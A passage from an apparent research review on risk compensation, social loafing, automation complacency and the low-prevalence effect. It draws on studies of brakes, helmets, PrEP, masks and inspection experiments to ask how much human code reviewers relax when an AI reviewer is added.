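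However, crash data alone don't show that drivers took more risks. On wet US roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, possibly just because they stopped faster than the cars behind them could.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, looked directly for riskier driving among people with anti-lock brakes. At several places in Ohio, its researchers secretly measured the speed of passing cars and used the licence plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with and without them travelled at about the same speed. Another NHTSA study, of ordinary driving, also found that people with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal with more force.

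The British research organisation TRL offered another explanation for the missing benefit. Accidents had increased among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. TRL suggested that many drivers could not get the full benefit of the system, perhaps because some couldn't press the pedal hard enough. Poor use of a safeguard can thus produce the same crash totals as overconfidence. Similarly, an AI reviewer could help less than expected if people dismiss its valid comments.

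Adaptive cruise control takes over part of the driver's task by adjusting the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, people using it drove faster, kept a smaller minimum gap to the car ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Careful and aggressive drivers reacted to it in much the same way. However, people may take more risks in a simulator because they can't get hurt.

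More recent evidence from real roads suggests that drivers do differ in how much they compensate. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used Israeli police records and found that car safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets. Compensation may be stronger among people who already tend to break rules, and an average across all drivers would partly hide this.

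### Bicycle helmets

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested 80 adults in a laboratory. Each wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and the experimenters presented the headgear only as a mount for the tracker. Participants then inflated a virtual balloon, and each extra pump could bring a larger reward but might burst it. The helmet group took more risks and scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire.

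A helmet can't protect anyone from a bursting virtual balloon, so these people were not taking more risk because the helmet made the risk smaller. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously activated ideas about safety and made people more willing to take risks in general. If that is right, the effect is broader than the one in the care-choice model, where people relax only because the safeguard reduces their expected loss. It would also mean that an "AI-checked" badge could make a reviewer less careful about problems that the AI never looks for. However, one laboratory result is weak evidence for such a broad mechanism.

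Most studies of actual cycling have not supported risk compensation. A 2019 systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from the same research group, supported it. In many of the other studies, people who wore helmets rode more safely.

That last pattern doesn't rule out compensation, since careful people may be more likely to wear helmets. Field experiments avoid this problem by having the same person ride with and without a helmet. When Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg did this in Norway, people who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without them, apparently because they had come to depend on them. Wearing a helmet had no immediate effect on the speed of people who didn't usually wear one, whereas new users in the Dutch seat-belt experiment sped up.

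*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, found no clear answer about how helmets change behaviour but concluded that their protection probably outweighs any such change. One of those meta-analyses adjusted its estimate for hypothetical risk compensation and got nearly the same result. Many helmet studies compare injuries among people who have already crashed, so they can show that a helmet protects the head in a crash but not whether wearing it made the crash more likely.

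Other people may also respond to someone's helmet. In 2007 Walker reported that drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet while cycling. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed the data and found no link between the helmet and passes closer than one metre. Walker disputes that conclusion. He was the only cyclist in the study, so the data support few conclusions about cyclists in general. In code review, programmers might similarly take less care with their changes after an AI reviewer is added, and human reviewers would then face more errors even if their own effort stayed the same.

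### HIV prevention and the limits of blinded trials

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Because it is so effective, many doctors worried that people taking it would use condoms less.

In the iPrEx trial (Grant et al., 2010), 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men received either a drug to prevent HIV or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. The drug reduced HIV infections by 44%. Sexual behaviour changed in similar ways in both groups.

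This comparison can't show whether PrEP causes compensation, because people can adjust only to the protection they think they have, and a blinded trial gives both groups the same information. Suppose participants believe that the drug prevents 80% of infections and that they have an even chance of receiving it. Everyone then expects 40% protection, including the people taking the placebo. If that belief makes them take more risks, it does so equally in both groups, and the difference between the groups is still zero, however large the effect.

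Researchers can partly test for risk compensation by asking participants which pill they think they are taking. In the iPrEx trial, those who believed they had the real drug did not increase their risky behaviour. But this comparison is not randomised, and people who guess they are on the drug are less sure of it than people whose doctor has told them so.

Blinding lets a trial estimate how well the drug works when both groups behave alike. Similarly, a shadow run of an AI reviewer, in which people don't see its comments, can show what the AI catches but not how people would respond to the comments. To measure that response, some people have to know they have the safeguard and others have to know they don't.

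The PROUD trial in England met that condition. McCormack and colleagues randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP either immediately or after a year, and everyone knew which group they were in. New HIV infections were 86% lower in the immediate group. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups, although some participants on PrEP seemed to take more risks.

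Protection in the open trial was about twice as high as in the blinded one, iPrEx. The two trials enrolled different people, but a major reason for the difference is that many iPrEx participants didn't take their pills regularly. Knowing that a safeguard is real can make people use it better, and this may outweigh any loss of care elsewhere.

Evidence from wider use of PrEP is less reassuring about behaviour. Traeger and colleagues combined 17 open studies in 2018 and found that the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher among users. Most of the studies also found an increase in sex without condoms. More testing among PrEP users could explain some of the extra chlamydia, and people may start PrEP when they expect to take more risks. Still, blinded trials had not shown this pattern.

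Condoms protect against many infections, but PrEP protects only against HIV. People who replace condoms with PrEP can remain well protected against HIV while becoming more exposed to other infections. Similarly, a code reviewer who stops reading closely because the AI finds most coding bugs misses design flaws that the AI cannot detect, so the code might have fewer bugs but a worse design.

Some researchers would prefer to drop the concept of risk compensation. *Give PrEP a chance* distinguishes it, as accepting more risk in exchange for some benefit, from disinhibition, which is a loss of self-restraint. More condomless sex among people taking PrEP, a medication that prevents HIV, could also mean that the drug has freed them from fear, which many users would count as a benefit. Whether the change is a loss depends on what the safeguard is for. Similarly, if an AI reviewer saves a human reviewer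 an hour that they spend well, whether the reduced effort is a loss depends on what the AI reviewer was meant to achieve.

### Masks and vaccines in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. The face-mask study mentioned earlier found that people did come closer, but that this offset at most part of the masks' protection.

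Yan and colleagues used location data from smart devices to study US mask mandates. After a mandate began, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more often. This may not be risk compensation, because mandates often began as businesses were reopening, and people may have taken a mandate as a sign that the government considered it acceptable to go out again.

A randomised trial in Bangladesh found the reverse of risk compensation. Abaluck and colleagues studied about 340,000 adults in 600 villages and promoted masks in some of them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. Physical distancing also rose, from 24% to 29% of the people observed, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The promotion may have made people think more about the virus, much as a seat belt may remind a driver of the risk of crashing.

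Early evidence on vaccination also gave little sign of compensation. Wright and colleagues followed UK adults from October 2020 to March 2021 and matched vaccinated participants with similar unvaccinated ones. Both groups reported following the rules more closely over time, with no clear difference between them. However, the study took place during a severe wave with strict national rules, so people had little freedom to relax. Participants may also have under-reported breaking the rules. The result is weak evidence of how vaccinated people behaved once the rules ended.

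### How common is compensation?

Wilde, who developed the theory of risk homeostasis, sees compensation almost everywhere. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with Robertson and the epidemiologist Barry Pless, he cites countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right as part of his evidence. After Sweden switched in 1967, road deaths dropped sharply and then returned to their earlier level. This suggests that people took more care when the roads felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to the change. But the switch itself did not make the roads any safer, so the example doesn't show that people would fully cancel out a permanent improvement in safety.

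In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams accepts that Wilde's theory is untestable but finds it plausible, and believes researchers often underestimate compensation. Adams also argues that accident statistics are a poor measure of danger. For example, if a road is so dangerous that nobody dares to cross it, no pedestrians will die there. This weakens the seat-belt studies somewhat, because pedestrians who noticed more reckless driving could have stayed away from the road, keeping deaths down.

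On the other side, Evans compares the idea that drivers restore a fixed level of risk to a belief in a flat earth. US road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. Pless published *Risk Compensation: Revisited and Rebutted* in 2016, but soon had to issue a *Correction* (2016) because the article had misquoted Gamble and Walker. The dispute continues in workplace safety research, where Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) call risk compensation well established and warn employers that protective equipment can give workers a false sense of security.

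Some of this disagreement is about what counts as compensation. Studies have found many changes in behaviour, from shorter gaps between taxis to less condom use, but far fewer that cancel the whole benefit of a protective measure. The evidence fits partial compensation in some settings better than either Wilde's general rule or the claim that people don't respond at all.

### Which safeguards produce larger offsets

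Evans compared 24 changes to roads, vehicles and driving conditions. People did not respond measurably to safety features they couldn't notice, such as beams inside car doors. They also responded little to features that only reduce injuries in a crash, even when those features were highly visible. Drivers did respond to better brakes, tyres and handling, because they could feel the improvement and use it to go faster.

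Evans and Herman measured this trade-off directly in an experiment that asked drivers to decide when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching car. A car with stronger acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. They still had a slightly larger margin than before.

A safeguard can do harm when it reassures people more than it protects them. In a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones, drivers hit 177 people at the painted crossings and 31 at the others. Per person crossing, the painted ones were still about twice as dangerous. The paint may have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful, though the city may also have painted the crossings that were already more dangerous.

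Given the earlier comparison of brakes and airbags, an AI reviewer seems more like better brakes than a seat belt. A weak AI reviewer that sounds confident might be closer to the painted crossing. The offset could still be much larger or smaller than in driving, because code reviewers, unlike drivers, aren't risking their own lives.

The table gives the offset as a share of the expected benefit where the evidence allows. "None detected" does not mean the offset was zero.

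| Safeguard | What researchers measured | Size of the offset | Did the net effect stay positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules, Peltzman | Deaths compared with a forecast | About 100% | No |
| US car safety rules, Crandall and Graham | Deaths inside and outside cars | Partial, much smaller than the benefit | Yes |
| Seat-belt laws | Deaths outside cars | None detected in the main models; about a fifth at the top of one estimate's range | Yes |
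| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Crashes and driving style | About 100% by number of crashes, less by harm | Not in crashes; probably in harm |
| Anti-lock brakes, US roads | Speed, acceleration and braking | None detected | Not measured |
| Adaptive cruise control | Speed and following distance in a simulator | Riskier driving, but no estimate as a share | Unknown |
| Stronger acceleration | Gap accepted when crossing traffic | About three quarters | Yes |
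| Painted pedestrian crossings | Pedestrians hit, relative to use | More than 100%, if the paint was the cause | No |
| Bicycle helmets | Speed and risk-taking | None detected in most studies | Probably |
| PrEP, open use | Condom use and infections | No visible loss of HIV protection; more of some other infections | Yes for HIV |
| Face masks | Distance and time at home | From partial to none | Yes in the Bangladesh trial |
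| COVID-19 vaccines | Self-reported rule-following | None detected while strict rules applied | Yes |

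## Less effort when two check the same thing

An AI reviewer does the same job as the human reviewer, so research on people who share a job may be a closer guide than research on seat belts and brakes, which protect drivers without doing any of the driving. Psychologists have found that people often put less effort into a task when they do it with others than when they do it alone, an effect called social loafing. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in groups than they did alone.

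*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), drawing on a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, reports that people loaf more when nobody can tell their contribution from anyone else's, when their partner performs well, when both do exactly the same work, and when the task seems unimportant.

In the earlier cost model, the reviewer would also relax if a good partner duplicated their work. Research on loafing shows that effort also depends on whether anyone can see who did what. In code review, colleagues can see who approved a change but rarely how carefully that person read it.

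### Two people monitoring one machine

Two people can check the same thing at the same time or one after the other. The psychologist Dietlind Cymek, who has run a series of experiments on both arrangements, calls them parallel and sequential redundancy in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024). Redundancy is parallel when two pilots watch the same autopilot together, and sequential when two radiologists read the same mammogram in turn. A sequential check is blinded if the second person can't see what the first one found, and non-blinded if they can.

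Two fully independent inspectors who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91%, and three would catch 97.3%, by the same arithmetic as for a person and an AI reviewer. But people who know about each other may not be independent. The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated in 2004 that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but a larger crew does worse.

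Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested parallel checking in a simulated chemical plant. Each of the 36 participants spent 48 minutes ordering supplies, exchanging coolant and supervising an automated system that controlled the plant's reaction chambers. To check one of the system's 144 decisions, a participant had to open two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others shared the supervision with a crewmate at the next workstation and knew that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the crewmates, and neither could see what the other had checked.

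People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while people with a crewmate each checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If each had checked as often as the solo participants and chosen decisions independently, they would have covered about 137, so on these averages loafing cancelled about half of the expected gain. The pairs' lead was clearest in the first eight minutes and mostly disappeared after that, as solo participants checked slightly more over time and paired participants slightly less. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were.

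The automated system in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could measure how often people checked but not how many faults they missed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People who worked with a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

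Another group in the 2018 experiments worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did find more failures than individuals. Their work overlapped just as much as that of the other pairs, so duplication alone can't explain the loafing. In the cost model, people who expect feedback have more to lose by missing an error. Expecting feedback may not always eliminate loafing, though. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, 2013) reports in its abstract that it reduced loafing in an earlier experiment, but not that it eliminated it.

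### Checking after a colleague

In sequential checking, the second person can learn how reliable the first one is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people looking for errors in documents. When a highly reliable person had already checked a document, the next person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first person was less reliable.

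Cymek and Manzey found a similar pattern in 2022, in two experiments that Cymek summarises. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. In the non-blinded experiment, those who checked second saw the ratings of a partner who was almost always right. They checked substantially less than people working alone and missed more of the defects their partner had missed. They also didn't put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone, so they weren't shifting attention to where it was needed more. People whose ratings went on to a partner did not reduce their effort, perhaps because the partner could judge their work.

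In the blinded experiment, nobody loafed in either position. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second check but did not eliminate it.

A partner's performance seems to matter more than their reputation. In research on inspecting copper parts by ultrasound, Bertović told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors found about as many flaws as inspectors who had heard nothing about their partner's experience. If people treat software the same way, reviewers may respond more to the mistakes they see the AI reviewer make than to a vendor's accuracy figures.

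### Searching for the letter E

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether loafing would also appear when people had only one task. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, and there were 36 Es in all. The images were blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, which let Cymek measure how long they searched and how much of each image they looked at. The frame around each set of four images changed colour after 24 seconds and again after 36 to prompt participants to hurry.

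One experiment was blinded, with 60 participants in the analysis. The other was non-blinded, with 57, and the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine Es for the second inspector to find unaided.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found out of 9 | False alarms in 320 images |
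|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded experiment: alone | 7.95 | 3.58 | 1.60 |
| Blinded experiment: pair together | 15.31 | 6.38 | 3.00 |
| Non-blinded experiment: alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Non-blinded experiment: first inspector | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Non-blinded experiment: second inspector | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Non-blinded experiment: pair together | 16.04 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

Target counts for the blinded experiment are averages over the four quarters of the session, and those for the non-blinded experiment come from the last quarter only.

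Second inspectors in the non-blinded experiment searched for significantly less time than first inspectors. But they were not significantly faster than people working alone, the comparison that defines social loafing. About two thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, a difference that just missed significance (*p* = 0.072). First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a partner would see their marks.

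Cymek suggests that loafing was weaker here than in 2022 because participants had no other tasks competing for their attention. If so, a busy code reviewer is more like the 2022 participants.

In both 2024 experiments, pairs found far more targets than individuals, but the result for non-blinded pairs is harder to interpret. Second inspectors seem to have noticed when the marks stopped. The area they searched held steady or rose slightly in the last quarter, while it fell in the other groups. They may therefore have been more alert than usual just when Cymek tested them. Cymek also calculated the pair's score by adding the finds of real first inspectors, who found fewer than half the targets, to those of second inspectors who thought their partner was nearly perfect. A real pair would not have combined such a weak first inspector with a second who had seen only perfect marks.

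### What blinding preserves and what it costs

In the blinded experiment, both inspectors searched about as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. Together they found 71% of the targets. Two people searching independently at the solo detection rate would find about 64%, so the pairs lost none of the expected gain.

These people did not relax just because they knew that someone else would check or already had. Bertović likewise found that inspectors who expected a second inspection detected about as many flaws as those working alone. This is mildly reassuring for teams whose AI reviewer runs after the human one.

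However, the chemical-plant pairs couldn't see each other's checks either, and they loafed, possibly because one careful person could verify the automated system almost perfectly, so a partner's check was obviously redundant. In the letter search, people working alone missed most of the targets and had good reason to think a second look would help. This doesn't fully explain the results, because participants in the blinded 2022 experiment did several tasks at once, much like the plant operators, and still didn't loaf. Whether people check at the same time or in turn may also matter.

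Cymek's blinded pairs were also strangers with equally little experience who never spoke to each other. Colleagues who know each other may behave differently. In interview studies that Cymek cites, health workers said that people double-checking medicines tend to take less responsibility, neglect the check when short of time and defer to authority.

Blinding also produces more false alarms, since two people who search independently will each make some. Blinded pairs made 3.00 per session, compared with 1.60 for individuals. Cymek reports this difference as significant at *p* = 0.035, but the test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.07.

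Second inspectors who saw their partner's marks averaged only 0.42 false alarms. A person who has watched a partner get everything right may hesitate to mark anything else, which prevents false alarms but could also stop them from reporting a real error they aren't sure about.

Even so, the non-blinded pairs made more false alarms in total than the blinded ones, because their first inspectors made so many. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weak evidence that blinding reduces false alarms. In real work, non-blinded second inspectors could also remove some of their partner's false alarms, but the scripted partner in these experiments never marked a wrong spot. A Dutch study of mammography screening that Cymek cites did find the expected trade-off, in which blinded readers detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

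A software team could hold back the AI's comments until its human reviewers had submitted their own, but the reviewers would then spend some time reporting errors that the AI had already found.

### When a partner makes people work harder

Working with others can also increase effort. People often do better on simple, well-practised tasks when someone else is present (social facilitation). Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment by Riether and others that found this effect with a robot in the room as well as with a person. People may also compete with a partner if others can tell their contributions apart, and they sometimes try harder to make up for a partner who performs badly (social compensation). A visibly poor AI reviewer might therefore make people more careful, as the less accurate AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment seemed to do for recruiters.

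Researchers disagree about how common loafing is outside the laboratory. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see lost effort as nearly inevitable partly because they relied heavily on laboratory experiments. Cymek expects loafing to be stronger in the field, where people feel less observed. Both could be right about different workplaces. But even if people in real teams work harder out of loyalty to colleagues or a wish to impress them, they seem unlikely to do the same for software.

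### The robot that missed five defects

Research on loafing alongside machines is newer. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without really thinking about them. In 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags alone, with another person, or with a robot. People produced about as much with a partner as alone, but those working with a robot tended to report the least effort.

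The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* is closer to code review. Participants inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, using the mouse to bring one small part into focus at a time, as in the letter search. Of the 42 people analysed, 22 worked alone and 20 worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm that supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. The robot also ran while people worked alone, but they believed it was inspecting different boards.

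The experimenters had scripted Panda's marks. It marked every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images. In the last block it marked 19 defects and missed five. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and people working with the robot found 3.30.

Residual detection was 66%, compared with 85% for the same defects when people worked without the robot's marks. The pair still did much better than a person alone. The robot marked about 95% of all 96 defects, while people alone found about 80%. If people kept all its correct marks, their lower residual detection reduced the expected gain by only about a twentieth.

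The statistical evidence is weak. Cymek and colleagues report *p* = 0.029 for the difference in detection, with a test statistic of *Z* = −1.83. That *Z* gives a *p* of about 0.034 on a one-sided test and 0.067 on a two-sided one. Their reported effect size implies a *Z* slightly further from zero, about −1.89, which gives 0.029 one-sided and 0.059 two-sided. Their *p*-value therefore appears to be one-sided, although they don't say so. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction of the effect, but the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level on a two-sided test.

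The groups may also have differed from the start. The experimenters advertised a "Human–robot-collaboration study" and a "Visual-inspection study" separately, so people knew which they were joining. With only five missed defects per person, a few lapses could also shift the average considerably.

If the difference is real, social loafing is only one possible explanation. Participants had seen the robot mark 72 defects in a row without a mistake, and their growing trust in it could have had the same effect. The marks may also have drawn their eyes away from unmarked parts of the boards. The experiment had no comparison group that worked with a human partner or saw the same marks from ordinary software. Cymek and colleagues chose a robot because people tend to treat physical machines more like social partners, so they would expect less loafing with an AI reviewer that has no body.

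The robot still marked most of the defects in the last block, whereas the scripted partner in the letter search stopped marking anything. That may be why the robot group missed more than people working alone, while the second inspectors in the letter search did not miss significantly more. When an AI reviewer misses a few bugs but makes many good comments, the human reviewer has as little warning as the robot group had.

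Over the first three blocks, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in effort, measured by how long people searched and how much of each board they looked at. The formal tests left out the last block, but average search times there were also similar. Afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

Cymek and colleagues suspect that people kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw. In earlier research they cite, people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error, but didn't notice the error and couldn't recall the information. A code reviewer could similarly scroll through every changed file without following the logic, and would then catch fewer bugs while spending the same time reading.

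People can also spend less time inspecting without missing more defects. Participants in both groups sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, probably because they were learning the task. Those working alone still found 85% of the five defects that appeared late in the session, compared with about 80% of defects over the whole session. An employer who tracked only inspection time would not have noticed that the people working with the robot were missing more.

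## Growing trust in a reliable checker, and errors that become rare

In the circuit-board experiment, people had watched the robot correctly mark 72 defects in a row before it missed one. Researchers who study how people work with machines have worried for decades about such runs of success, mostly in aircraft cockpits. They call the result automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. After repeatedly finding nothing wrong, the person checking the system starts to look less often, and isn't looking when it finally fails.

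Trust can reinforce itself once it leads a human reviewer to stop checking the AI reviewer's verdicts. The human then learns of a failure only when it becomes obvious, for example because the program crashes. Every unnoticed miss looks like another success, so the human's trust can keep growing even if the AI reviewer is getting worse.

### Steady and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level,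 and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine performed at a constant level caught substantially fewer of its misses than people whose routine varied in performance. The constant group included people whose routine was poor throughout, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as quality.

When monitoring was people's only task, they detected failures very efficiently no matter how reliable the routine was. This fits Cymek's suggestion that loafing was weaker in the letter search because participants had no other task.

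Deliberately varying an AI reviewer's reliability might therefore keep people alert, but the AI reviewer would miss many more errors. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors and a complacent person catches 40% of the rest, for a joint detection rate of 88%. If the AI reviewer alternated between 80% and 40%, it would catch 60% on average, and the person would have to catch 70% of the rest to keep the joint rate at 88%.

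The reliability of AI reviewers already varies without anyone planning it, since they do worse on some kinds of code than on others. This variation can keep people alert only if they notice it, and human reviewers who have stopped checking probably won't.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means following an automated system's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, as when a code reviewer approves a faulty change because the AI reviewer had no comments on it. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's wrong advice, as when a code reviewer insists on an unnecessary fix that the AI suggested.

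The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and half used only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), volunteers with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it.

A report on this research, *Automation*, compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that the aid, not a general tendency toward complacency, caused the errors of omission. But people with the aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked properly.

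Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose people respond correctly 5 percentage points more often when the aid works and 45 points less often when it fails. The aid then helps overall only if it fails on fewer than one event in ten.

One proposed remedy is to hold people accountable for their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with professional pilots of highly automated aircraft. Telling pilots they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, whatever the experimenters had told them. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a company could get people to check more by making them feel accountable.

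Pairs in Cymek's monitoring experiments checked more when they expected individual feedback. Perhaps accountability works less well on pilots because their profession already holds them responsible, so an experimenter can add little. Expecting feedback also differs from getting a general reminder of responsibility, because people know that someone will find out what they missed.

### Bainbridge's irony

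"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is still the usual starting point for this subject. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate its central irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses the skills and awareness of the situation needed to step in, so the operator is least prepared when help is needed.

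Being out of practice is a different problem from misplaced trust. A warning might be enough to fix complacency, where a reviewer could catch the error but doesn't look for it. It won't help much when a reviewer is out of practice, because they may look straight at the error without recognising it. If an AI reviewer catches the routine bugs, junior developers may also get less of the practice that would later let them find the difficult ones.

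Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony now applies to people who supervise AI agents, AI assistants that carry out many steps by themselves. They make this argument in a position paper, and part of its evidence on oversight comes from developers' own reports. Skill clearly matters for oversight, as the study of coding agents described below found, but showing that AI use erodes skill would require following the same people for much longer.

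### When checking less makes sense

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that much of what researchers call complacency could be sensible behaviour. Attention is limited, so a person with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Researchers need to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy would require.

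A standard rule of probability shows how quickly sensible checking can stop. If someone starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees *n* correct results and no failures, the chance that the next result is wrong is

1 / (*n* + 2)

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always finds any failure, and the person loses 60 minutes if a failure is missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 5/60, or one in twelve, so the person should stop checking after about ten correct results. By the same rule, the estimated chance of a failure on the next defect after the robot's 72 correct marks is 1.4%. The robot missed 5 of 24 defects (21%) in the last block, so an observer who followed the rule would have badly underestimated the risk without being careless.

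The rule assumes a constant failure rate, which is a poor assumption for software updated every few weeks. It also leaves out the value of occasional checks for noticing when the rate changes. Even a reviewer with good reason to trust an AI reviewer should therefore keep checking now and then.

The 1993 experiment doesn't fully resolve Moray's objection. People who had nothing else to do caught failures well, but sensible people would check often in that situation, because checking didn't take attention away from anything else. People with the changing routine may also have had good reason to look more often, since they had learned that it could get worse at any time.

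People may be right to skip some checks. In better tests, experimenters therefore fix the error rate and the costs, calculate how often a person should check, and count how often they do. In Cymek's simulated chemical plant, people had to open two readings to check a decision, so the experimenters knew exactly which decisions had been checked.

Whether people know how little they have checked can also help distinguish a deliberate choice to skip checks from complacency. Someone who skips a check on purpose should be less sure that the result is correct, while someone who is complacent may feel as sure as if they had checked.

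In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. On their account, people shift attention away from the automated task when other tasks compete for it. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. People can also look at the right information without taking it in, as the circuit board inspectors may have done.

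### When serious defects become rare

A good first checker can make the next reviewer's job harder, even if that reviewer doesn't know the checker exists, because it removes many of the errors and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear.

The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this low-prevalence effect by changing how often a target appeared in a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

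Researchers have since found the effect in searches for targets such as letters, road hazards and skin lesions. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Cancers are very rare in breast screening, at about three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such searches with older research on vigilance, in which people watched for brief signals. Radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they like, but they still miss rare targets.

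One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain one. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, a person should report a target only if what they see is more than

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely with a target present as without one. As *p* falls, this threshold rises, so people who apply it will make fewer false alarms and more misses. Researchers call the change a criterion shift, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, carried out a meta-analysis of it.

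*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, also from 2026, offers a rival explanation, that people disengage more often when there is little to find. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Making it easier to raise a doubt might help reviewers who notice something odd but let it pass because their threshold is high. Shorter review sessions might do more for reviewers who never notice it because their minds have wandered.

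### Two defects in 92 changes

Suppose 10 of every 100 code changes contain a serious defect, and an AI reviewer blocks 80% of those before a person sees them. The person then sees 92 changes, 2 of which have a serious defect, so prevalence falls from 10% to about 2%. By the formula above, the threshold rises from 9 to 45 times the cost ratio, so a reviewer who follows the formula will need five times as much evidence before objecting.

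If the miss rate rises by the same amount each time prevalence halves, Wolfe's two figures put that rise at about four percentage points. As a rough prediction, the person would then miss about 16% of defects at the original prevalence and 25% after the AI reviewer has checked the work.

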